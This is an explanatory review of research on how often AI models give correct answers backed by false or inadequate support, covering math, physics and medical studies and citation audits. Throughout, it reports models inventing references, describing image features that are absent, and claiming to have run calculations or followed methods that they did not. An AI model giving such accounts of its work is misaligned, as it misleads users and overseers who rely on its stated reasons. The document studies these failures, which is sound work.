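# How often correct AI answers rest on confabulated supporting evidence

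## What it means for a correct answer to have confabulated support

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, usually supports its answer with reasons, such as a calculation, a citation, or a description of a picture the user uploaded. Those reasons can be false even when the answer is right. People rely on them when deciding whether to trust the answer, and they also reuse them. A lawyer who copies an invented citation into a brief has a problem even if the legal point is sound.

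A doctor might ask a chatbot how too much homocysteine, an amino acid, weakens bone. The chatbot might correctly describe an imbalance between the cells that build bone and the cells that break it down, but cite a nonexistent paper, complete with authors, journal, year and PubMed number. *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT* (Alkaissi and McFarlane, 2023) reports a similar case. ChatGPT gave two doctors two correct statements of this kind, then five references whose titles matched no real paper. One of the PubMed numbers belonged to a report on titanium staples in urological surgery. This case is less clear-cut than the first example because the doctors wanted the references mainly to check a third statement, about vitamin K, which was false.

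A bookkeeper might ask an AI for the total of an invoice for 17 items at $24 and 12 items at $15. The response gives 17 × 24 = 418, 12 × 15 = 170, and a total of $588. The total is right, but the products should be 408 and 180. One is ten too high and the other ten too low, so the errors cancel. This example is made up, but *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which models miscalculate slightly on a multiple-choice question and still pick the correct option. This was rare, accounting for about 1% of the faulty outputs from two of the models.

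In the last case, a trainee uploads a chest scan, and the response gives the right diagnosis but cites a small nodule in the left lung that isn't on the scan. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) read leading models' explanations of their answers to medical image questions and found correct answers justified by "describing nonexistent features in the image". They give examples but don't report how many they found.

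### Confabulated, inadequate and unfaithful support

Support is anything a response offers as grounds for its answer, including reasoning steps, calculations, citations, descriptions of an image, and reports of work done. It is confabulated when it is invented or false but the response presents it as genuine. The nonexistent paper, the two wrong products and the missing nodule all qualify. So does a real source credited with something it does not contain, which is harder to catch because the source turns up in a search. Emsley's (2023) editorial *ChatGPT*, in the journal *Schizophrenia*, describes both kinds. Emsley received references he could not trace and wrong accounts of papers he knew well, some of them his own.

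Emsley also objected to the term "hallucinations", because hallucinations are false perceptions and a chatbot that makes up a reference has not misperceived anything. He preferred "fabrications and falsifications", or "confabulations" if one assumes no malice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also chose "confabulation". In the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST applies the term to systems that "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content". The definition explicitly includes "confabulated logic or citations that purport to justify or explain the system's answer", because these may lead people to trust the output when they should not. NIST's example is a wrong answer with logical-looking steps attached, but the definition does not require the answer to be wrong, so it also covers false steps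 behind a correct answer.

Support can also be inadequate, meaning that it contains no falsehood but does not establish the answer. Suppose the question is which whole number from 1 to 10 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The response correctly answers 8, and its only reason is that 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. That is true, but it is also true of 2 and 5, which the response never rules out. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a clinical example. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, picked the right diagnosis for a patient whose pupils reacted to near objects but not properly to light, but it gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, a condition with the same sign and a very different cause.

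The boundary between inadequate and confabulated support is not perfectly sharp. If the response had added that the number "must" be 8 because of the first remainder, a strict reader could call that inference false and the support confabulated. Studies also define their categories differently. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) count what they call solution hacks, which are correct answers in which a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search replaces the step that the problem was meant to test. Many of these are plain cases of inadequate support, such as a recalled answer checked only against conditions that other answers would also meet.

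One of their main examples is less clear. The problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the search bypasses the number theory that the examiners wanted to see. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so a match proves the answer correct. The support is adequate, even if it shows little of the skill being tested. The invoice response, by contrast, probably wouldn't meet their definition of a hack, because it uses the expected method of multiplying and adding but does it badly. A hack rate and a confabulation rate can therefore differ on the same set of answers and both be accurate.

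Support is faithful if it is what actually led the model to its answer, so even a valid argument can be unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model, Claude, adds 36 and 59 internally. The computation follows two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, however, Claude's response describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is a valid way to show that 36 + 59 = 95, but it isn't how the model reached its answer.

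In the invoice example, the false working may have come before the total. The model could have computed the products as 418 and 170 and added them, in which case the working accurately records how it reached the total. It could also have reached $588 by some other route and then filled in two products that sum to it. The text would be identical in both cases. Anthropic's researchers saw something like the second case when they gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard problem, and it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

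Whether the support is true and whether it is faithful are the same question only when the support describes the model's own work. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but researchers found no trace of one. Their tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so this doesn't prove that the calculation never happened. If it didn't happen, the claim is both unfaithful and confabulated.

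### The flawed-support rate

Give a model 100 questions with known answers. It gets 80 right, so its answer accuracy is 80%. Somebody then reads the support behind those 80 answers and finds it confabulated or inadequate in 16 of them. The flawed-support rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. Support-adjusted accuracy, the share of all questions with both a correct answer and sound support, is 64 out of 100. In general:

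support-adjusted accuracy = answer accuracy × (1 − flawed-support rate)

which here is 0.80 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64.

Ren and colleagues use the same two quantities under other names. For each question, they set C to 1 if the answer is correct and H to 1 if the solution is hacked, and to 0 otherwise. Their "derivation-adjusted accuracy" is the average of C(1 − H) over all questions. The fraction of accuracy that this adjustment removes, (accuracy − adjusted accuracy) / accuracy, equals the hack rate among correct answers. In the example above, it is (80 − 64) / 80, or 20% again. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they report an accuracy of 48.1%, a hack rate of 21.0% among correct answers, and an adjusted accuracy of 38.0%. They treat their hack rates as lower bounds because their detector misses many expert-confirmed hacks.

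*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses another label, "Right-for-Wrong-Reasons", for the share of correct final answers whose reasoning scores below 0.8 on the paper's scale. A stricter cutoff would raise the rate, and so would a broader definition of a flaw. If 6 of the 16 flawed cases in the example were confabulated and 10 were merely inadequate, a study that counted only the confabulated cases would report 7.5%, while one that counted both kinds would report 20%.

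The choice of which responses to count matters as much as the definition. A general hallucination rate usually covers all responses, including wrong answers, which tend to come with bad reasons. If all 20 wrong answers in the example also rest on flawed support, the overall rate is 36%. If those 20 answers have otherwise sound support, the overall rate drops to 16%. The rate among correct answers is 20% in both cases, so the overall rate is a poor guide to it. Jin and colleagues report both kinds of rate for GPT-4V. Errors in recalled medical knowledge ran from 11.6% to 13.0% across all its answers and came to 8.9% among the correct ones.

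The share of citations that are fake is another measure. If each of the 80 correct answers cites five sources, there are 400 citations, and 80 fakes would make up 20% of them. If those fakes are all in the same 16 answers, the flawed-support rate is also 20%, but if each answer has one, the rate is 100%. Emsley repeats a figure from an audit of ChatGPT's medical writing, in which 47% of 115 references were fabricated. That figure cannot be converted into a flawed-support rate without knowing which answers the references belonged to and whether those answers were right.

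### Benchmarks, judge models and reasoning traces

Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a convenient example because its grading instructions are public. It has 2,500 difficult questions in over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. The instructions require the model to write an explanation, then its answer, then a confidence score.

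A language model acting as a judge, in this benchmark OpenAI's o3-mini, then marks the response. Its prompt tells it to extract the final answer, compare that with the reference answer, and "focus only on whether the answers match", without attempting the problem itself. The explanation that the tested model had to write does not affect the mark.

There are decent reasons to grade this way. Matching a short answer takes little effort, and a judge can do it on questions far too hard for it to solve. The exam's makers knew that a right answer can come from bad reasoning, so they encouraged question writers to change any question a model had got right that way, for instance by altering the number of answer choices. This makes lucky guesses less likely on the finished exam, but it doesn't check the reasoning of models that take it later.

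The judge prompt in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) includes the instruction "Ignore any explanation in the prediction". Under a rule like this, the homocysteine answer, the invoice and the chest scan would all earn full marks. So would a correct final answer supported by a mirage, the subject of *MIRAGE* (2026), in which a model confidently describes an image it never received.

Besides a model's explanation, a grader could read its reasoning trace, the steps that many current models write before or alongside the answer. A trace may contain false starts that the model corrects before answering, so a wrong step counts as support only if the final answer rests on it. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes an experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University trained a model only on correct traces. The model still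 sometimes produced invalid traces alongside correct solutions. Outsiders often cannot check for this in the leading commercial systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces. An outside grader usually has only a summary of the trace or the explanation in the response.

A judge model can check the reasoning as well as the final answer if its instructions require it. The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs the judge to check a mathematical solution step by step and mark it flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported, even when the final answer is correct. The listed flaws include random guessing and skipped steps as well as errors of arithmetic and logic, so the prompt covers inadequate support as well as confabulated support. This task is much harder than comparing two answers because the judge has to recognize bad steps.

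Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, separates three things that a grader might check: whether the answer is right, whether the model reached it legitimately, and whether the cited work exists. Ordinary benchmark scoring covers only the first. Naboulsi points out that a fake reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who does not look it up, so careful reading is not enough to detect it.

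## Expert review of the reasoning behind correct answers

The most direct way to find flawed support is to have subject experts read it. Researchers give a model questions with known answers, keep the responses whose final answer is right, and ask mathematicians, physicists or doctors to check the working. The share they reject is the rate of flawed support among correct answers. Because the models made these errors while trying to answer, researchers don't have to assume that planted errors resemble natural ones.

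Published rates from this kind of review range from under 5% to 100%. Some of that spread is due to the difficulty of the questions, and much of the rest to the instructions reviewers were given.

### Mathematics

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) includes an early count of flawed reasoning behind correct answers from Minerva, a language model that Google trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The researchers read its answers to 100 school competition problems from the MATH collection, 20 from each of five difficulty levels. They counted an answer as a false positive if it was right but the reasoning was incomplete or incorrect, so the count combines inadequate and confabulated support. The rate was under 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The average was 8%, weighted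 by how often the model answered correctly at each level.

These rates come from small samples. They are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 correct answers per level, in which case 30% means six answers. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 20 runs from about 15% to 52%. The upward trend is more reliable than the individual rates because larger studies have replicated it.

Lewkowycz and colleagues then looked for the worst cases by having Minerva attempt each problem 256 times and selecting 270 problems where exactly one attempt reached the right answer. They read 25 of these correct attempts. Eleven were sound, and four had correct reasoning that skipped steps. Of the other ten, four used a wrong method, four had the right approach with a minor mistake, and two needed a diagram that the model had received only as drawing code. Ten out of 25 is 40%, though the paper reports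 roughly 30%.

In one of the wrong-method cases, the problem asks how many whole numbers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. Four of these 226 numbers are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva's solution gives the first cube in the list as 25³, which is 15,625, and the last as 250³. It then takes rough logarithms of these, 4 and 7, calculates 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, treats this as the number of cubes, and subtracts to get 222.

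Reviewers can also be too lenient. Another problem was to find sin(arcsin 0.5 + arcsin 0.4) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva added and subtracted the numbers inside the arcsines, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues classified this as correct reasoning with unexplained steps, but the first factor is about 0.80 and the second about 0.11. The errors cancel because sin(x + y) × sin(x − y) always equals sin²x − sin²y, which here is 0.25 − 0.16. The working is false in the same way as the invoice with two wrong products.

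*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a much larger review, collected solutions from twelve openly available models in the Qwen and Llama families. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution, counting missing justifications as well as errors of calculation, logic and concept. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they found a wrong step in 3.5% of the 200 solutions that reached the correct answer. The rate was 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, two collections that reach olympiad level, with 500 such solutions reviewed for each of the three. The rate rose with difficulty for every model, and none stood out as much worse than the others.

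The MATH figure is more than double Minerva's, although these models were newer. The difference probably reflects the reviewing at least as much as the models. At least three specialists read each solution to find its first bad step, and a single missing condition was enough to fail it.

Harder problems should have higher rates because their answers can more often be guessed. On an easy word problem, doing the arithmetic properly is almost the only way to get the answer. On an olympiad problem, the answer is often a small number or a simple formula that one can guess from a few cases, and nearly all the work is in proving it. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for every function f satisfying f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). Trying simple forms quickly turns up f(x) = kx, which is the complete answer, but checking that these functions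 work does not rule out others.

The study covers 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The researchers tested OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0. Seven evaluators, all former national-level medallists or people who had finished or were pursuing a relevant PhD, sorted the solutions into correct, partially correct and incorrect. The team lead reviewed their verdicts in parallel and discussed the borderline cases.

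On problems with a definite final answer, the models' accuracy ranged from 30.8% (o1) to 63.2% (DeepSeek R1). None of the correct answers from DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 or o1-mini came with a fully correct solution, compared with 12.5% of o1's and 14.3% of o3-mini's. Depending on the model, then, 86% to 100% of correct answers had flawed support. These percentages are probably based on small counts. For example, o1's figures would fit eight correct answers to 26 problems, with one fully correct solution among the eight.

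The evaluators held each solution to the standard of a complete olympiad proof, so a rate near 100% doesn't mean that nearly every solution contained an invention. Inventions do seem to have been common, though. Mahdavi and colleagues sorted the faults into types, and "Inventing Wrong Facts", which covers made-up theorems and definitions, was the most frequent for four of the five models. That count covers all the faulty solutions, most of which had no correct final answer, so the share among correct answers could be quite different.

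*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less extreme result, based on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 problems with definite answers from several contests. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience reviewed each solution in three rounds, with a different reviewer each time. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, and guessing from a pattern was one of the listed faults. The models got 117 answers right, an answer accuracy of 80.1%. Only 58 of those 117 had sound reasoning, which gives a flawed-support rate of 50.4% and a support-adjusted accuracy of 39.7%.

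The source of the problem made a large difference. The models answered 13 olympiad problems correctly and didn't have a sound solution to any of them. In a Chinese preliminary contest, 24 of 52 right answers had flawed reasoning, and in a set from an online problem-solving forum it was 22 of 52. (Anyone quoting the paper should take care with the forum set. The introduction gives 57.7% as the flawed share, but in the results that is the sound share.)

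#### Why extra attempts did not help

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether repeated attempts at the same problem lead a model to sound reasoning. It tested general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. It used 100 problems from MATH, 90 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and 100 from Omni-MATH.

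The reviewers rejected a correct answer if its reasoning had any of four faults. The first was a jump in reasoning. In one example, a Llama model answered an AIME problem by writing seven headings, such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes", deriving nothing under any of them, and then giving the correct answer, 245.

The second category, logical error, includes unjustified assumptions. A Qwen model had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It assumed particular values at three points, solved for the coefficients and got 17. It then checked that this polynomial meets the condition, but gave no reason why another polynomial couldn't have a larger sum.

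The remaining categories are calculation errors and conceptual errors, and their examples include false statements. One solution gives the sum of the cube root of 4, the cube root of 2 and 1 as about 3.318. The correct sum is about 3.847, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way. In another solution, the model built a tower of powers with too few 24s and still got the right last digit.

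The instructions also let reviewers ignore minor errors that didn't affect the final answer. The cube-root mistake arguably fits that description, yet Wang and colleagues present it as a clear example of a calculation error. Reviewers must have relied a good deal on judgment to decide which errors to count, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed.

Their text ranks the models and datasets without stating the rates. For the largest Qwen model, the flawed-support rate was higher on harder datasets. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had clearly higher rates than the mathematical ones. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Zheng and colleagues found no such difference between models, so the difference may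 be specific to these models or to AIME.

To test the effect of extra attempts, Wang and colleagues generated up to 256 solutions per problem and selected one. In one method, they scored the solutions with a reward model, a separate model trained for that purpose, and selected the one with the highest score. In another, they grouped the solutions by final answer, chose the answer whose group had the highest total score, and read the highest-scoring solution in that group. They also tried two search methods that build a solution step by step and score the steps along the way.

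More attempts raised both answer accuracy and accuracy after human review, but the gap between the two remained at every number of attempts. This makes sense because grouping by final answer lets an unsound solution add to the total for the right answer just as a sound one does. A good reward model might score a sound solution higher, but only if the attempts include one. On a problem beyond the ability of the model generating the solutions, all the correct answers among 256 attempts may have been reached by luck.

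The problem is worst for pass@N, a metric that credits a model if any of N attempts reaches the right answer. A model with a 1% chance of stumbling on the answer in each attempt will do so at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. In the AIME results, pass@N was far above the accuracy of the solutions that the reward model picked, but much of that lead disappeared once people had read the reasoning. Minerva's lone successes show a similar pattern, with flawed solutions in ten of 25 cases, compared with an average rate of 8%.

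Wang and colleagues drew many separate attempts from models that are now old. They didn't test models that write long reasoning traces before answering, or methods in which a model revises an earlier attempt.

### Physics

The best evidence on recent models comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark whose grading instructions ignore the explanation. They started with 228 questions in physics and neighbouring fields, then removed those with images and those with multiple-choice answers, which a model can guess. They also dropped questions that tested recall or were ambiguous or ill-posed, and set nine aside for a pilot, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions.

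Of the 99 questions the team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. The final set includes 14 questions with corrected answers. Without these corrections, some solutions would have counted as correct because they reproduced an error in the answer key, and the flawed-support rate would have had the wrong denominator.

Of the 237 solutions, 154 (65%) reached the correct final answer, and 24 of those (15.6%) contained a false step. Treating the 154 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 22%, though they are not fully independent because up to three of them answer the same question.

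Yeadon and colleagues defined an error as a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They did not count omitted proofs, unsupported but plausible claims, or abandoned approaches as errors, but they did count any false statement made along the way, even if the model later corrected it. The 15.6% figure therefore excludes inadequate support, and a guess with no argument behind it could count as error-free if everything in the solution was true.

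The labels came from both physicists and AI models. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 annotated all of them, and GPT-5.5 argued against its verdicts. Claude then gave a final verdict after seeing the exchange and a fresh annotation by GPT-5.5. One of the models being tested therefore also helped mark the work. The physicists and the AI models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance.

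The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. He settled 42 of the 237 labels this way, including 16 of the 24 in the numerator, so one person made the final decision on two-thirds of the cases counted there. Some of those decisions may have been about which step was the first false one, rather than whether any step was false.

The effect of the 24 errors on the solutions matters even more for interpreting the rate. Eight were in reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired before its conclusion. Seven were side claims that the answer didn't need. Another seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that were too small to change the result or occurred where they couldn't affect it. The argument for the correct answer failed in only two solutions.

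One of those two concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The solution's reason for answering "down" was that the amplitude goes down. The answer was right because the added mass also lowers the frequency, but the reasoning was about the wrong quantity. The other solution involved counting how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. It incorrectly listed two of the values as exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was unaffected.

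The same 24 solutions can therefore give several rates. Leaving out the eight abandoned or repaired errors, because the answer doesn't rest on them, gives 16 out of 154, or 10.4%. Leaving out the side claims as well gives 5.8%. Counting only the solutions whose argument fails gives two out of 154, or 1.3%. A physicist who wants to know whether the answer has a valid derivation might care most about the last figure, but a student copying the solution into notes should care about the first, because they could still learn a false side claim.

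The reviewers may also have missed some errors. They knew the correct answers, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors in correct solutions harder to notice. Similarly, giving judge models the correct answer did not measurably help them find these 24 errors.

### Medicine

The best-known medical figure comes from a study by Jin and colleagues, who gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, 207 Image Challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which pair a clinical picture with a multiple-choice question. GPT-4V answered 81.6% correctly. Physicians working without reference materials scored 77.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

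The prompt told GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties compared each part with the journal's own explanation and rated it correct, partially correct or incorrect. Of the 169 correct answers, 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers and the reasoning in 12.4%, while the medical knowledge was flawed less often than either. Some answers had flaws in more than one part. GPT-4V's accuracy was 81.6%, but its support-adjusted accuracy, which counts only correct answers with no flaws, was about 53%. Physicians scored 95.2% when they could use outside resources, so their advantage looks much larger against the support-adjusted figure.

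The image errors varied in seriousness. In one case GPT-4V described three CT images when there were two. In another it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to see that two pictures of skin lesions showed the same disease from different angles. The rating guidelines grouped missed, misread and nonexistent findings together, so the 35.5% cannot be split into confabulated and inadequate support.

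Most of the questions were rated by only one physician. For 34 internal medicine cases, Jin and colleagues recruited additional physicians and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest for image descriptions (0.470), which also had the most reported flaws, and higher for medical knowledge (0.562) and reasoning (0.698).

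A second study of GPT-4V appears much more favourable. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the model in October 2023 on image questions for the US medical licensing exam. For 150 questions from a commercial question bank, a physician, a nurse and a medical student compared GPT-4V's explanation with an expert's, without knowing which was which or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly. Of the 95 questions GPT-4V got right, 61 comparisons ended in a tie, 19 favoured the expert's explanation and 15 favoured GPT-4V's.

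This doesn't contradict the finding of Jin and colleagues, because a preference is a different kind of judgment. A fluent explanation can read as well as an expert's and still misdescribe the image. Yang and colleagues checked explanations for specific errors only in the 55 wrong answers, and found that 42 misread the image. They report no such count for the correct answers, so the study doesn't show how often those rested on flawed support.

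The reviewers found that 20 of the 95 explanations for correct answers did not cover the evidence needed to reach the answer. Fifteen of the 95 lacked an interpretation of the image sufficient to support the choice. The nurse agreed with the physician's ratings 86% of the time, and the student agreed with them 95% of the time.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also measured completeness. It introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions without images. For each response, medical experts judged how many reasoning steps the question required and how many of those steps the model's explanation included. The average share included ranged from 45.3% for Med42-70B to 75.9% for MedGemma-27B, a Google model specialized for medicine.

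Those scores cover both right and wrong answers, so they are not flawed-support rates either. OpenAI's o3 had the highest answer accuracy of the twelve models, at 69.2%, but scored below MedGemma on reasoning, even though MedGemma's answer accuracy was 38.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some models reached the right option by flawed reasoning while others reasoned well for most of the way and then chose wrongly, and they show examples of both. The scoring method may also contribute to this mismatch. It gives credit for each required step and deducts nothing for added false statements, so a long explanation has an advantage over a short one even if the short one is entirely true.

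For models released since then, the closest figure is from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026). It reports reasoning-trace errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%) across 17 models. Error rates ranged from 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The most common errors were in process, such as stopping the search too early or settling on a diagnosis too soon. Invented information was rare.

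The 8.8% figure is a share of all evaluations, including those where the model was wrong, and the errors it counts are mostly lapses in diagnostic method. Comparing it with GPT-4V's 35.5% therefore doesn't show that the problem has shrunk by three-quarters. The figures for individual models are also fragile, because each model had only about 59 evaluations and a rate of 1.7% represents a single faulty trace.

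### Comparing the rates

The table lists the reviews that give a rate for correct answers.

| Review | Correct answers read | What counted as a flaw | Flawed-support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Probably 20 per level | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | 8% on average, 30% at the top level |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,700 | Any error or missing justification | 3.5% to 51.8%, rising with difficulty |
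| Mahdavi and colleagues | Probably few per model | Anything short of a full olympiad solution | 86% to 100% |
| Guo and colleagues | 117 | Any step that does not follow | 50.4% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 | False statements only | 15.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | 169 | Errors or omissions in any of three parts | 35.5% |

The newest models, tested in the physics study, had a lower rate, but this is weak evidence of progress because the studies used different rules. An unproven guess based on a few small cases would fail under Guo and colleagues' rule but could pass under the physics study's. A miscalculation that the model later fixes would count as an error in the physics study, but Wang and colleagues' reviewers could ignore it. To tell whether the models improved or the rules were more lenient, someone would have to apply one rule to old and new models on the same questions.

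Reviewers also find it easier to agree that a solution is sound than to agree on what is wrong with it. Zheng and colleagues started with three reviewers per solution and added up to two more until three agreed. The first three had all agreed on 96% of the GSM8K solutions and 80% of the Omni-MATH solutions that were eventually judged free of errors, but on only 67% and 48% of those judged to contain one. Part of that difference arises because reviewers had to name the same step to agree on an error. The team discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement. If flawed solutions were discarded more often, as seems likely from these figures, the published error rates are somewhat too low.

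Similarly, in the pilot for the physics study, pairs of reviewers agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error and 43% of the time on exactly where it was. A flawed-support rate depends only on the first judgment, so it is more reliable than any claim about which kind of error is most common.

Reviewers can miss errors that they lack the expertise to recognize. In the GPT-4V study, the physicians who answered more of the questions correctly themselves also found more flaws in the model's reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.917. But there were only nine physicians, each with a different specialty, and the model's reasoning may have had more flaws in some specialties than in others. Doctoral students in mathematics working for Zheng and colleagues became so hesitant on olympiad problems that the team gave them reference solutions. When questions are at the limit of reviewers'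 ability, some of the support they approve is probably flawed.

Expert review is slow. Expert grading on MedThink-Bench took about 62 hours on average, compared with less than an hour for a small judge model. Narrowing the interval around a rate of 15% to plus or minus three percentage points would take roughly 550 correct answers, more than three times as many as the physicists had, and would give only an overall rate, with no breakdown by model. The models also change in the meantime. Yeadon and colleagues consulted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 while settling their labels, and both were already successors to models whose solutions the team was marking.

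## Audits of cited sources: whether they exist and support the claim

Checking a citation means finding the cited document and reading it. Software can do much of this work, so citation audits are far larger than expert reviews of reasoning. The physics study covered 237 solutions, while the largest audit below covers 761,495 citations. But most audits don't record whether the cited claim was true, so they can't show how often correct answers have flawed support.

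*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) found that the cited page contradicted the answer in only 0.9% of cases where the answer was correct. Audits that also count missing support find problems in roughly 10% to 30% of citations.

### One citation, step by step

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave language models unsolved biomedical research questions and tools for searching databases such as PubMed. One model, asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, reported that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91% and cited PubMed ID 34407296.

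An auditor would first check that the source exists by looking up its PubMed ID. If the ID leads to a real article, the citation passes this check, and many audits stop there.

The auditor would then check whether the source supports the claim. The article is an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine, so it does not support the claim.

A bad citation doesn't make a claim false, so checking whether the claim is true is a separate step. In this case, the response gives a roughly correct efficacy figure with confabulated support. It names the correct trial in its text, but its citation number leads to the wrong paper.

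If a response gives a title and authors as well as an identifier, the auditor has to compare them with the record, because a working link can lead to a different paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a reference to "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" whose identifier is valid but belongs to a paper with a different title and different authors.

A source can also exist and contain the claim attributed to it, yet still be poor evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats the quality of the evidence as a separate check, which covers things like a study's design, date and patients. A personal blog might give the same drug dose as the response, but a doctor would want a better source. Most of the audits below don't count this kind of inadequate support.

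### Whether the source exists

The best-known early figures are from 2023, when Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up the 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Newer models still invent references at similar rates when they have to work from memory.

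#### Models without web search

Naser's audit covers 69,557 references from ten models, most of them smaller and cheaper than their makers' flagships. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%), while GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%).

All ten models invented more references when Naser asked for "recent and influential" ones than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, with overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both rates are above the average of about 42% for the whole audit, presumably because they cover only some of the prompts. A famous old paper appears in many other documents that a model has trained on, while a recent one may appear in none. When Naser raised the same topics without asking for references, none of the 3,030 responses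 contained a formal citation.

These rates depend on matching software, which searched three scholarly databases for each reference and scored the best match from 0 to 100. References scoring 80 or more counted as real. Naser then had another model search the web for a sample of the rest. Of 75 references the software had classed as invented, eight were real. Of 75 "probable" matches, with scores from 65 to 79, 71 were real. The published rates appear to count probable matches as invented too. The true rates are therefore probably lower, by an amount that depends on how many references were probable matches.

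Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, labelled 17,443 references from four older models as existing, fabricated or unresolved. Under the simplest prompt, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references existed, 15.7% were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. Counting the unresolved references as fabricated would raise the fabrication rate from 16% to 62%. A hand check of 35 unresolved references from across the study found that 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 were still unclear. If Claude Sonnet's unresolved references divide in the same way, at least 37% of all its references were fabricated.

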